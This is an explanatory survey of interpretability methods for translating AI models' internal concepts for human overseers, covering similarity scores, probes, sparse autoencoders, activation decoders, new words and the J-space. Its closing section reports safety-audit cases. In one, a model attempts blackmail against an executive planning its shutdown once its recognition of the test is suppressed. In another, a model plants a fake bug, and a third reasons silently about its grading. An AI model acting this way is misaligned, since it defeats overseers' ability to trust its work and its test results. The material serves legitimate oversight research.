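Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares distances. Researchers take a set of items and measure how far apart each pair is in a person's representation, *d*ₕ(*i*, *j*), and in the model's, *d*ₘ(*i*, *j*). The score is the correlation between the two lists:

RSA = corr(*d*ₕ(*i*, *j*), *d*ₘ(*i*, *j*)) over all pairs of items.

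Suppose the manager's distances are 1 between a brewery and a pub, 3 between the brewery and a hospital, and 3 between the pub and the hospital. The system's distances for the same pairs are 3, 1 and 3, so the correlation between the two sets is −0.5. The method is useful because it doesn't require individual units to match, and training leaves their arrangement largely open.

The score can be high even when the manager and the system disagree about a customer on which the plan depends, such as the brewery. A hundred customers form 4,950 pairs, and only 99 of them include the brewery, so the score could still be close to 1 if the two agreed about every other customer.

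Larger models can also score higher by chance, because the score for two unrelated representations grows roughly with the ratio of units to items. The correction by Gröger and colleagues sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that nearly all scores from shuffled data fall below, and rescales the remaining scores so that a perfect match still scores 1. If the rescaling is linear, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.14. Even a corrected score has no unit of time or length, so the manager can't use it to tell how long a translation would take.

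### When can a variable take a human name?

A causal definition by Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, comes closer to what she needs. They ask when a person can safely give one of her own names to something inside a machine. (They call this alignment, but it concerns shared meanings and has nothing to do with shared aims.) Imagine that she has a knob for each of her concepts and can watch the machine's variables while she turns the knobs. In the simplest case, where her concepts don't influence each other, a machine variable *M* is aligned with her concept *H* if

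*M* = *μ*(*H*, *N*),

where *N* is independent random noise, and two conditions hold:

1. *M* responds only to the knob for *H*. With that knob fixed, turning the others leaves *M* unchanged.
2. As she turns the knob for *H* up, *M* on average always rises or always falls.

A variable that measures temperature on a reversed scale meets the conditions, because she can easily learn that high means cold. One that adds temperature and size together fails condition 1. One that assigns numbers to temperatures in scrambled order meets condition 1 and may contain all the information, but it fails condition 2 because she would have to learn it value by value.

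Matching labels don't guarantee that a model's concepts align with a person's. In one example from Marconato and colleagues, a program learns the shape and size of figures that always appear in the center of a picture. When the figures later appear elsewhere, the variables for shape and size also reveal position, which they are not supposed to encode. They call this concept leakage, and a test of whether the program names shapes correctly could miss it.

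Concepts can also match one by one but differ in how they are connected. Marconato and colleagues describe a person and a machine that both have variables for the temperature and color of a piece of metal. The person knows that heating metal changes its color. The machine's model lacks this connection, so it predicts that the color will stay the same when the temperature rises. The manager could have the same problem with "demand". She expects demand to fall when prices rise, but the system's "demand" might be an average of past orders. The two could match closely in the company's records and still lead to different predictions about an untried price increase.

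The definition also connects the mismatch to the number of examples a person must label. With ℓ yes-or-no concepts, learning to convert an unaligned representation into her concepts might take up to 2^ℓ labeled examples, compared with a number proportional to ℓ if the representation is aligned. For 20 concepts, that is 1,048,576 examples against about 20. At half a minute per label, it is more than 8,700 hours against ten minutes. The larger figure is a worst case, and real concepts probably have enough structure to avoid most of that labeling.

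Researchers can test condition 1 by changing one factor at a time and recording which variables change, and condition 2 by checking whether bigger changes in the factor go with bigger changes in the variable. But Marconato and colleagues knew of no measure suited to human concepts that influence each other, as business concepts nearly always do. They also stress that alignment is always with a particular person, since a physician and a patient need different explanations. They add that an inattentive or overloaded reader can misunderstand even perfectly aligned concepts.

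### How much information can a reader use?

In standard information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, though it is useless to someone without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure that depends on the reader. Let *V* be the set of ways in which a particular reader can make predictions. The usable information that a representation *R* gives her about an outcome *Y* is

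*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*),

which is her uncertainty about *Y* without *R* minus her uncertainty with it. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, for instance by decrypting a message. Translating a model's concept would do the same. It adds nothing to what the model's layers contain, but it makes some of it usable for the overseer.

Suppose half of all customers belong to the system's grouping. The manager's uncertainty about each customer is then 1 bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A simple program that reads the right layer predicts 95 percent of cases, so it gets 0.71 bits of usable information. The manager gets nothing from the same numbers. If a translation lets her predict 90 percent, she gets 0.53 bits, about three quarters of what the program gets. (This assumes that she is as confident as she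 is accurate, and that both kinds of error are equally common.)

The figure can be negative in a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that this happens when the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the input. If an explanation persuades the manager to lower her probability for the correct answer from 50 to 20 percent, it has given her −1.3 bits. Since she already has the company's reports, the fairest test measures how much the translation adds to them. *Conditional probing* (2021) tests a model's representations this way, comparing predictions from a baseline alone with predictions from the baseline and the representation together.

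A related method measures how hard it is to extract a human concept from a representation. Researchers often train a probe, a small program that tries to recognize the concept from a layer's values, and report its accuracy. But a probe may do well even with random labels, as *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) points out. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who can already see the representation. The sender transmits the first *t*₀ labels in full, trains a probe on them, uses its predictions to shorten the next batch, retrains it on all the labels so far, and continues. With *K* possible labels, the total is

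*L* = *t*₀ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct labels in batch *i* before seeing them.

Suppose 800 customers each have one of two labels. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If the next 100, 200 and 400 labels take 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 bits each, the total is 320 bits. With another representation, those three groups might take 1, 0.9 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 460 bits. The probe ends up equally good in both cases, but it needs many more examples with the second representation.

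The method requires labels, so it works only for concepts that people can already recognize. For a concept that only the model has, the manager could reverse the method, using the system's grouping as the labels and her own reports as the representation. If the region and product line in her reports hardly shortened the code for those labels, her vocabulary would have very little she could use to translate the concept.

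### How long is the translation?

A sparse autoencoder is an interpretability tool that learns a dictionary of features, each of them a direction in one of a model's layers, and rewrites the layer's values as a sum of a few of them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat this as a message whose length they can calculate. If *L*₀ features are active out of a dictionary of *D*, and the strength of each takes *B* bits, then the length is at most about

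*L*₀ (*B* + log₂ *D*),

because picking one of *D* features takes log₂ *D* bits. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they take 65 active features, a dictionary of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength. This gives 1,405 bits for each token, which is a word or part of one. Sending all 768 of the layer's values directly would take 5,376 bits.

A dictionary can also be too large. At the extreme, it would have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and only one entry would be active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the length of each message at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits. The moderate dictionary still has the shortest messages, though by less than they report, but it is the only one of the three dictionaries whose messages lose information. Its messages account for 93 percent of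 the variance in the layer's values.

The same arithmetic can show when a new word is worth adding. Suppose two features are each present in 10 percent of cases. If they are independent, describing them separately takes 0.94 bits per case, and adding a third feature for the combination raises this to 0.95. If they nearly always occur together, in 9 percent of cases, the third feature reduces the total from 0.94 to 0.60. So the manager should probably coin a name for the brewery's group if its characteristics usually occur together.

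These lengths leave out the work of learning the dictionary, because a computer can spread that work over any number of messages. For a person, it is the investment that Arrow described. At one minute per feature, learning 25,000 features would take 417 hours. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, which would take about 267,000 hours at that rate. An overseer would need only the features that bear on her decisions, but somebody has to identify them. She also has to be able to understand each feature separately, because 25,000 features form more than 312 million pairs.

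The length of an explanation means little unless we also fix how much error is acceptable. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore define the best explanation as the shortest one whose loss stays below a chosen limit ε. Lowering ε can make this explanation longer but never shorter.

### How much gets lost in English?

Bits are also a poor guide to reading time because people read words. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that uses plain English instead of a dictionary of features. One model describes an activation, meaning a layer's values at one point in a text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

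FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports a score of about 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. This is probably the closest thing to a published figure for what is lost in translating recent commercial models' concepts. But the score measures whether a program can recover the numbers, and a false description can help it do so.

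Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the tool on four open models. An AI reader given only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. But the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the claims in the descriptions. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave several invented names instead. When Lek and colleagues trained the tool themselves on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. These figures don't measure falsehood exactly, because some unsupported claims may describe something the model inferred from the text.

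The score can also miss information that a reader would find useful. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, which gives the reader 1 bit of information. But left and right average to zero, so the best reconstruction is no more accurate than it would be without the description, and the description gets no reward.

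Readers may struggle to tell a good description from a bad one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had an AI model compare true descriptions of activations with alternatives. The model chose the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of different activations, but in only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons with fluent versions of the true description that contained one to four false claims. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Training a natural language autoencoder for longer doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that results on all their tests of its usefulness for auditing improved early in training, but that some could later get worse.

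### Does the translation help anyone predict the model?

The most practical test of an explanation is whether a reader who has it can predict what the model will do, which researchers call simulatability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures it as

Sim = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it,

using another AI model as the reader. If the manager predicts 60 percent of the system's groupings from her own knowledge and 75 percent with an explanation, the explanation scores 15 percentage points.

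The subtraction is essential because readers can often guess the model's answers without an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used test cases in which the model was wrong half the time, so a reader who always gave the correct answer would match it in 50 percent of cases. AI readers that saw only the task and the possible answers matched it more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets, so they must have anticipated at least 40 percent of its mistakes. Replacing the answers with labels such as "Class 1" prevented this, but then the highest-scoring "explanation" only revealed what each label stood for. Real explanations helped most clearly on hard distinctions, such as anger versus annoyance, which is mildly encouraging because overseers mostly need explanations for hard cases.

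A stricter version is to test whether a translation helps predict how a model's behavior would change if its prompt were edited. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behavior from real conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such edits would change the behavior, using either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools, which were two autoencoders and a model trained to answer questions about activations, improved its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and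 the behavior, but explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

This null result comes from two open models. The same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a model to hide something, but those hidden behaviors were artificial, so the null result may be a better guide to ordinary oversight.

Testing explanations on AI readers is cheap, but people may not do equally well with the same explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests both human users and AI judges. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that fluent explanations didn't necessarily help an AI reader predict a model's answers, which suggests that fluency isn't enough for people either. It also found that, among explanations that pointed to parts of the input, those built from whole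 sentences of evidence helped more than the others.

An overseer also needs more than prediction. The manager might predict exactly which customers the system will put in the group and still not know whether the grouping is a good reason to close a warehouse.

### A word, a sentence and a page

Suppose the manager can get the grouping translated as a word, a sentence or a page. The word is "seasonal". The 25-word sentence adds that orders rise after a sudden cold spell and fall when local events are canceled. The 400-word page adds exceptions and examples. She reads 200 words a minute, half of all customers are in the group, and each wrong prediction takes her five minutes to sort out. The shares she predicts correctly are invented for illustration.

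| Translation | Reading time | Customers predicted correctly | Usable information per customer | Total time, 1 customer | Total time, 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 2.5 minutes | 250 minutes |
| Word | under 1 second | 65% | 0.07 bits | 1.8 minutes | 175 minutes |
| Sentence | 8 seconds | 80% | 0.28 bits | 1.1 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Page | 2 minutes | 92% | 0.60 bits | 2.4 minutes | 42 minutes |

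A graph of wrong predictions against number of words would start at 50 percent, drop to 35 percent with the first word and reach 20 percent after 25 words. The curve would then flatten, because the next 375 words remove only another 12 percentage points. A better translator or a reader who knew more about the business would lower the curve. If part of the concept cannot be put into the reader's words, the curve levels off above zero, and extra pages add reading time without reducing errors.

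The time she spends sorting out wrong predictions corresponds to the diagnosis cost in Crémer and colleagues' theory, except that she can reduce it by reading a longer description. The page takes about 1.9 minutes longer to read than the sentence but saves 0.6 minutes per customer, so reading it saves time overall if she has at least four customers to check. Similarity is the same in every row because a longer description doesn't change her concept or the system's.

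### How many hours does a concept take?

The table treats reading a page as the same thing as understanding it. A more realistic formula for the time to use a concept *n* times is

*T* = *l* + *nu*,

where *l* is the time to learn it and *u* is the time per use. If the customer grouping takes six hours to learn and three minutes per use, ten uses take 6.5 hours, or 39 minutes each, and 200 uses take 16 hours, or just under five minutes each.

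None of the studies discussed here measures *l* for an overseer learning a concept from a model. Karvonen and colleagues report that one investigation of a model's behavior costs $1 to $2 in fees for the AI system that runs it. That figure excludes the time a person needs to understand the result. Specialists tracing the computation inside a Claude model needed a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of a few dozen words. But this is the time to analyze a prompt, not to learn a concept, and the specialists were not overseers with a decision to make.

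Some studies of explanations measure or limit the time people spend on them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to work out the goals of a game-playing AI agent, and those who took longer overall were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.33). Time spent is therefore a poor measure of understanding unless researchers also fix the accuracy people must reach. *SketchXplain* (2026) instead fixed the time, showing people explanations of an image classifier for between 33 and 500 milliseconds and then asking what the classifier had predicted. The same design with hours in place of milliseconds would show how accuracy changes with time spent, which overseers need to know.

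Evidence on how the cost changes with capability is just as thin. The four models that Lek and colleagues tested differ in size:

| Model | Parameters | Questions about the text answered correctly | Score for predicting the model's behavior | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 79% | 83 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 85% | 83 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 86% | 84 | 76% |
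| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 83% | 65 | 76% |

Descriptions of the larger models contained fewer unsupported claims, but the reader was worst at predicting the largest model's behavior. These results don't establish a trend in translation cost, because the models come from three developers and so differ in more than size. All of them are also well behind today's best systems.

*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied description length probing to an early language model and found that better versions tended to have shorter codes for a grammatical concept, although code length did not distinguish versions over a wide range of quality. Human concepts may therefore become easier to find as models improve, which would lower the cost of translating them. Concepts that people lack could become harder to translate at the same time, and a probe for a human concept would not detect this.

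An informative experiment would give overseers several models of increasing capability that do the same task, and record how long the overseers take to learn to predict, say, 90 percent of each model's decisions on new cases. Weber and Camerer's merger experiment shows that it is feasible to time people as they learn an unfamiliar code. The experimenters would have to choose concepts by how much they affect the model's decisions. If they kept only concepts that had proved teachable, as the AlphaZero study did, they would underestimate the time needed.

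## Can interpretability tools translate a model's internal concepts?

An overseer who has no time to study a model could use a tool to translate its concepts. Researchers have created dictionaries that split a layer's values into labeled features, decoders that describe the values in sentences, and new words that stand for a model's concepts. All of these require access to the model's internal numbers. The warehouse manager could have this access to an open model, but with a closed commercial one she would depend on what its developer chose to tell her.

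### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary without labels from people. Each feature is a direction of fixed length in one layer, and for every input the tool gives each direction a strength of zero or more. Training adjusts the dictionary to make this sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ,

where *x* is the layer's actual values, *d*ᵢ is a direction and *f*ᵢ is its strength. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of many features, so most strengths end up at zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

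This can separate concepts that share units. In the earlier example, two units represent three concepts. When the first two concepts are both present, scoring each concept separately gives those two only ½ each. The smallest strengths that reproduce the units' values are 1, 1 and 0, which is correct. A sparse autoencoder only approximates this solution, because it calculates all the strengths in one quick step instead of searching for the best ones.

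The features in the dictionary have no labels. To label one, a person or another AI model examines the inputs that activate it most strongly and tries to work out what they have in common, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe as sometimes difficult. A label that fits these inputs can still be wrong for the rest. Suppose a feature is active for 1,000 customers and the 20 strongest cases are all garden centers. If only 300 of the 1,000 are garden centers, the label "garden center" fits all 20 cases but is wrong for 70 percent of the customers.

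Familiar labels can also hide differences between a model's concept and the human one. OpenAI researchers found a single unit that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that a newly invented label would have been better for this reason.

A dictionary also leaves part of the layer's values unexplained, which was 7 percent of the variance in Ayonrinde and colleagues' calculation for GPT-2. The unexplained part may still be important, because variance measures how large a pattern is, not how much it affects the output. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the gaps in a dictionary's coverage can also be unpredictable. If the manager finds no feature for a concept, that is therefore only weak evidence that the system doesn't use it.

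Much of what a dictionary does cover may not interest her much. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that only a small fraction of features point in directions tied to concepts a Claude model could readily put into words. Most of the others dealt with grammar and low-level bookkeeping.

In 2025, simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders in some direct comparisons. Wu, Arora and colleagues tested ways of steering models, or intervening to make their output show a chosen concept, and reported in their title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep three kinds of secrets, then tried to extract them. Among the methods that looked inside the model, sparse autoencoders did best on only one kind of secret, according to *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen,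 Chua and colleagues, 2025). The logit lens, which treats a middle layer's values as if they came from the last layer and reads off the words they favor, did best on the other two.

Dictionaries can still be useful for oversight despite these comparisons, because they can turn up a concept that nobody thought to look for. The experimenters knew which concepts or secrets they were looking for, and for a known concept with labeled examples, it is usually easier to train a probe. The manager would still have to recognize an unexpected concept among a dictionary's thousands or millions of features, and according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the outputs of sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves".

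### Decoders that answer in sentences

An Activation Oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues started from a copy of the model they wanted to read and trained it as follows:

1. They ran the original model on a text and recorded its values *v* at one or more positions in a layer.
2. They wrote a question for the oracle, such as whether the text was positive, with a placeholder for each recorded activation.
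3. After the oracle's second layer, they added the recorded values to the placeholder's own values *h*, giving *h* + ‖*h*‖*v*/‖*v*‖.
4. They adjusted the oracle to make the known correct answer more likely.

The formula scales the recorded values to a standard length. This lets the oracle read activations from different layers, but it discards any information in how large the values were.

Training needs questions with known answers, and there were about a million of them. Some were about hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones. Training took 10 hours of processor time on one type of chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer type for a model with 70 billion.

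The researchers then tested the oracles on facts they had trained into other versions of the models but that appeared nowhere in the text. When a model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. For a secret instruction hidden in encoded text, the figures were 59 and 52 percent.

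Another test used 100 fictional people with six facts each, such as a favorite food. The oracle saw only activations from a sentence giving the person's name. For the open models, it got about 14 percent of the facts right, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it got 35 percent right. But when asked directly, the open models answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people correctly. They did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been firmly represented. When a model isn't hiding something, asking it directly can be much more accurate than reading its activations.

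Even a correct answer may tell the overseer only what she could have read for herself, because a decoder can sometimes reconstruct the text that the model was reading and answer from that. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to prevent this with new training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's reasoning in two and ask about the second part. It was supposed to choose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations.

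This and other changes raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The new questions contributed the largest gain. The answers also became less vague. But further training on particular tasks consistently failed to beat a simple probe. Bauer and colleagues recommend the oracles mainly for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

The natural language autoencoders built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't need known answers, because their training relies on reconstructing activations from the descriptions. The describing and reconstructing models both start as copies of the target model and are first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At this stage, the descriptions typically account for 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that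 allow more accurate reconstruction, which raises the figure to between 60 and 80 percent.

The descriptions stay readable because of the summaries used at the start and a penalty that discourages the describing model from drifting, not because of this reward. This helps explain why they can read like competent summaries and still contain invented names.

### Telling a wrong answer from a right one

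Karvonen, Chua and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often answer even when they have little information. Style is a poor guide to accuracy, since even an AI reader could barely tell true descriptions from fluent but partly false ones.

Asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only answers that mostly agree improves accuracy. Bauer and colleagues tested this on the secret-word task, where single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. They drew ten answers to each question and kept a result only if at least eight agreed. These results were right 94.3 percent of the time but covered only 19.4 percent of the questions. If these rates applied to the manager's 100 plans, she would get answers for about 19 of them, and one of those would probably be wrong. This method also can't catch an error that the decoder makes every time.

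A decoder can contain useful information that doesn't show in its answers. On one test of whether a model was telling the user what he wanted to hear, the original oracle nearly always answered "no", so it was right 50 percent of the time. But in 83 percent of random pairs of one positive and one negative case, it scored "yes" higher for the positive case. Someone with a set of known cases could therefore set a better threshold for "yes". Giving the oracle more activations can also help. On questions about why a model was about to backtrack, its average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it was given activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one.

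Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for claims that recur in a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of neighboring positions in a text, because these are more likely to be true. They also trust the themes of a description more than its details. If a text mentions a dynasty, for example, the description may falsely name one of its kings.

Researchers can also test whether a description is related to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description of its activations suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When this change was strong enough, the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description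 reflected something real in the model, although some of the new lines were odd.

Checks of this kind take skill and time. The manager could ask a decoder a question in a few seconds, but verifying the answer might take a specialist longer than the hour the manager has.

### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues proposed adding a neologism, or new word, to a model's vocabulary for a concept that would otherwise take a long description, and then using it in ordinary sentences. They collect pairs of responses, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. They then train only the numbers that represent the new word, so that a request containing it makes the first kind of response more likely. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

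Their first demonstration taught human concepts to Gemma, an open model from Google. When requests in ordinary English specified a length range of up to 1,000 words, Gemma's answers to the test questions never fell within it, but they often did when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. Another new word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 percent chance of finding the number. Its guesses varied much more with the new word.

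Oversight also needs words that convey a model's concepts to people. Hewitt and colleagues made one for Gemma's idea of a good answer by having Gemma score its own responses and training the word on the best and worst. When asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma produced responses that averaged 3.8 out of 5 on its own scale, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The difference is modest, but the examples were informative. The "good" response to a request for a tiramisu recipe used effusive language, while the "not good" response refused to give a recipe on safety grounds.

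In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could explain such words. They trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, using 2,100 examples each. Then they asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's explanation. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal responses and the training examples each version closed.

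| What the prompt contained | Flattery | Frequent use of "like" | Wrong answers | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new word | 103% | 103% | 103% | 92% |
| A long description | 100% | 32% | 127% | 83% |
| The best one-word synonym | 33% | 5% | 24% | 39% |

On average, translating the new word into a long description lost little of its effect, but translating it into a single existing word lost more than half. The loss also varied widely between concepts. The description for frequent use of "like" closed less than a third of the gap, although that concept is easy to state in English.

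A description of a new word can produce the intended behavior in a model without making the word's meaning clear to a person. The long description of the word for wrong answers called for a reply that was either enthusiastic and slightly confused or unhelpful and brief, often a random word or string of characters. It produced even more wrong answers than the word itself, but a reader would probably not guess from it that the concept was "incorrect".

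Some of the model's one-word synonyms were stranger, such as "lack" for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. They resemble the two armed services' uses of "aircraft", because an overseer would recognize the word but misunderstand it.

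Other synonyms may reflect how training began. The researchers started the new words for wrong answers and for frequent use of "like" from the existing word "single". The model's synonyms included "small" and "tiny" for one and "solitary" and "lone" for the other. These look like leftovers from "single", so a model's account of a new word may partly describe the word's starting point rather than the meaning it gained in training.

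People already had names for all seven concepts. A harder test used responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. This is closer to a concept that people lack. Prompts with the new word produced such responses 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for prompts with five examples instead. So a person can request something she cannot define. The manager could have a word trained on pairs of customers, one inside the system's grouping and one outside it, and use that word in her instructions, but she would still have to learn what it meant from examples.

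### How much of a model's processing can words reach?

Dictionaries and decoders start from all of a layer's values. Gurnee and colleagues looked instead for the part of those values that a model is ready to put into words. They call it the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

They calculated this table between a given layer and the last one, and averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

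*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′)/∂*h*(*t*),

where *h*(*t*) is the layer's values at position *t* in the text and *h*(final, *t*′) is the last layer's values at the same or a later position. Combining *J* with the model's own rule for turning last-layer values into words gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A push in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token at some point.

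The averaging removes effects that depend on one prompt. A representation of spiders might favor "eight" when the question is about legs, but its more general connection with the word "spider" should stand out over many contexts. The J-space consists of the patterns that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can form together.

Gurnee and colleagues found that models use these patterns to reason as well as to speak. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" in its middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

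The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in a layer's values, but that share doesn't measure how much of a model's reasoning words can express. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which made up 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another concept, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

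But Anthropic says that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. When the researchers suppressed the J-space's most active directions, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed at nearly all questions that required an unspoken intermediate step.

In one experiment, information influenced a model's decisions without appearing in its J-space. Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage and broke the lines at about the right width, which requires keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-space, and interfering with number directions didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same interference changed the answer. Asking a question can therefore bring information into a form that the model can report.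 But the answer may come from a different process than the one that produced the plan, so the manager should be careful with it.

The method finds directions only for single tokens, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. A concept without a name could at best appear as a collection of related words. For example, the system's customer grouping might show up as "weather", "event" and "cancel", and the manager would have to guess how the words fit together. The grouping might also not show up at all, like the line breaks.

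Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check but much less than a full replication.

### What the translations cost

| Tool | Building it | Using it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature dictionary | Train it for a layer, then label thousands or millions of features | Find the relevant features and check their labels | Concepts without a feature, and part of the layer's values |
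| Activation Oracle | About a million examples and 10 to 90 hours of processor time for open models | Ask a question, then repeat it and check the answer | How certain the answer is, and often the correct details |
| Natural language autoencoder | Train two models based on the target | Read descriptions at several positions and check them | 20 to 40 percent of the variance, and often the correct details |
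| New word | About 2,100 examples per word for simple concepts | Learn the meaning from examples or the model's description | Whatever the description leaves out |
| J-space | Average the effects over 1,000 prompts, without training another model | Interpret a list of words | Automatic processing, concepts without a one-token name, and how the words relate |

The effort of building a tool matters less than it may seem, because many overseers can share the tool. The effort of using it recurs with each decision. A first reading takes far less effort with a decoder than with a dictionary, but much of the work is now checking whether the decoder's sentences are true. New words suit concepts that come up often, but someone has to notice a concept before anyone can train a word for it.

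### Have these tools changed decisions about deployed models?

The clearest practical success was in finding a fault in training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. They could confirm the explanation from the data, so they didn't have to trust the tool.

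Interpretability can also change what people conclude from a safety test. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it read the scenario. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 percent). The original result therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was, though removing the directions may have affected more than its recognition of the test.

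Anthropic's researchers used both kinds of tools on cases from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one case, the model failed to find a real bug and decided to plant a fake one. The words "panic" and "fake" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything that suggested deception. In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, a natural language autoencoder revealed that the model was reasoning, without saying so, about how its answers would be graded.

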